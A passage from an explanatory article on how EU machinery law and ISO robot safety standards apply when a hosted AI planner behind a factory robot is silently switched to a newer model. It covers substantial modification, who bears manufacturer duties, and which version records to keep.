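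Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO's *Robotics* (2025)). Part 2 covers the finished application, from design and integration to operation and maintenance (ISO (2025)). A company that buys an arm and connects it to a remote planner is doing work that Part 2 covers, so the company's own safety file is the natural place to record the planner's version. Part 1 excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it doesn't apply to a home robot or a guide robot in a shopping centre.

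### A planner changes under the same name

Suppose a robot that carries parts around a factory enters service in March 2027. Its manufacturer tested it with a hosted planner. In June, the provider starts sending requests for that planner to a newer model, as Google did with several models in 2026. The robot still requests the planner by its old name and gets valid answers.

The Machinery Regulation puts duties on machine manufacturers, importers and distributors. A provider that only rents out a general-purpose AI model is normally none of these, so the Regulation doesn't oblige it to warn anyone. The robot's manufacturer must take corrective action once it has reason to believe that a robot it sold no longer meets the requirements. An email from the provider could give it that reason, but the provider may send the email to the factory, which holds the account. The factory also has duties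 to its workers under workplace safety law. The manufacturer and the factory should agree in their contract who monitors the provider's notices and who can stop the robot.

Whether anyone must go through a new conformity assessment depends on the Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification". The change must meet all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine's first sale or use.
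- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The reroute meets the first condition if changing a remote model counts as modifying the machine, and the second if the manufacturer approved only one planner version. Suppose the new planner sends the robot on a shorter route through an aisle where people walk, which increases the risk of a collision. If the robot's existing scanner handles people safely, the last condition isn't met and the change isn't a substantial modification. If the factory has to add a second scanner and reprogram the safety controller, the change probably is a substantial modification.

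Most reroutes would probably not meet the last condition. They can still make a robot less safe than it was in testing, so not meeting this legal condition is a poor reason to skip a new risk assessment.

When a change qualifies, the person who "carries out" the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the factory switches planners itself, that person is clearly the factory. The answer is much less clear after a reroute, because the provider made the change without touching the robot and may not know that the robot exists. Treating the provider as a robot manufacturer would be odd, but so would holding the factory responsible for a change it did not make. A list of approved versions reduces this uncertainty, because an identifiable person must then decide to use each new version.

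The records that the law clearly requires might contain nothing about the change. On the narrow reading of "installed", the Machinery Regulation requires the first three records in the table, and the others are optional for the factory.

| Record | What it would show after the reroute |
| --- | --- |
| List of installed software | No change |
| Five-year log of safety software | No entry, because nobody uploaded anything to the robot |
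| Evidence of configuration changes | No entry, because the robot requests the same name |
| Provider's notices | The announced date and the new model |
| Version field in each reply | The new name, if the provider reports it |
| Signed responses with a weight commitment | The first reply from different weights, if attested hardware holds the signing key |

The factory should keep the optional records together with the test results for each approved version. Keeping them for five years would match the retention period for the Regulation's software log, although manufacturers must keep a machine's technical documentation for at least ten. The records take up little storage space. If the planner answers every five seconds during an eight-hour shift, and each signed record takes about 250 bytes, the records fill 1.4 megabytes per shift, or about 1.8 gigabytes over five years of 250 shifts each.
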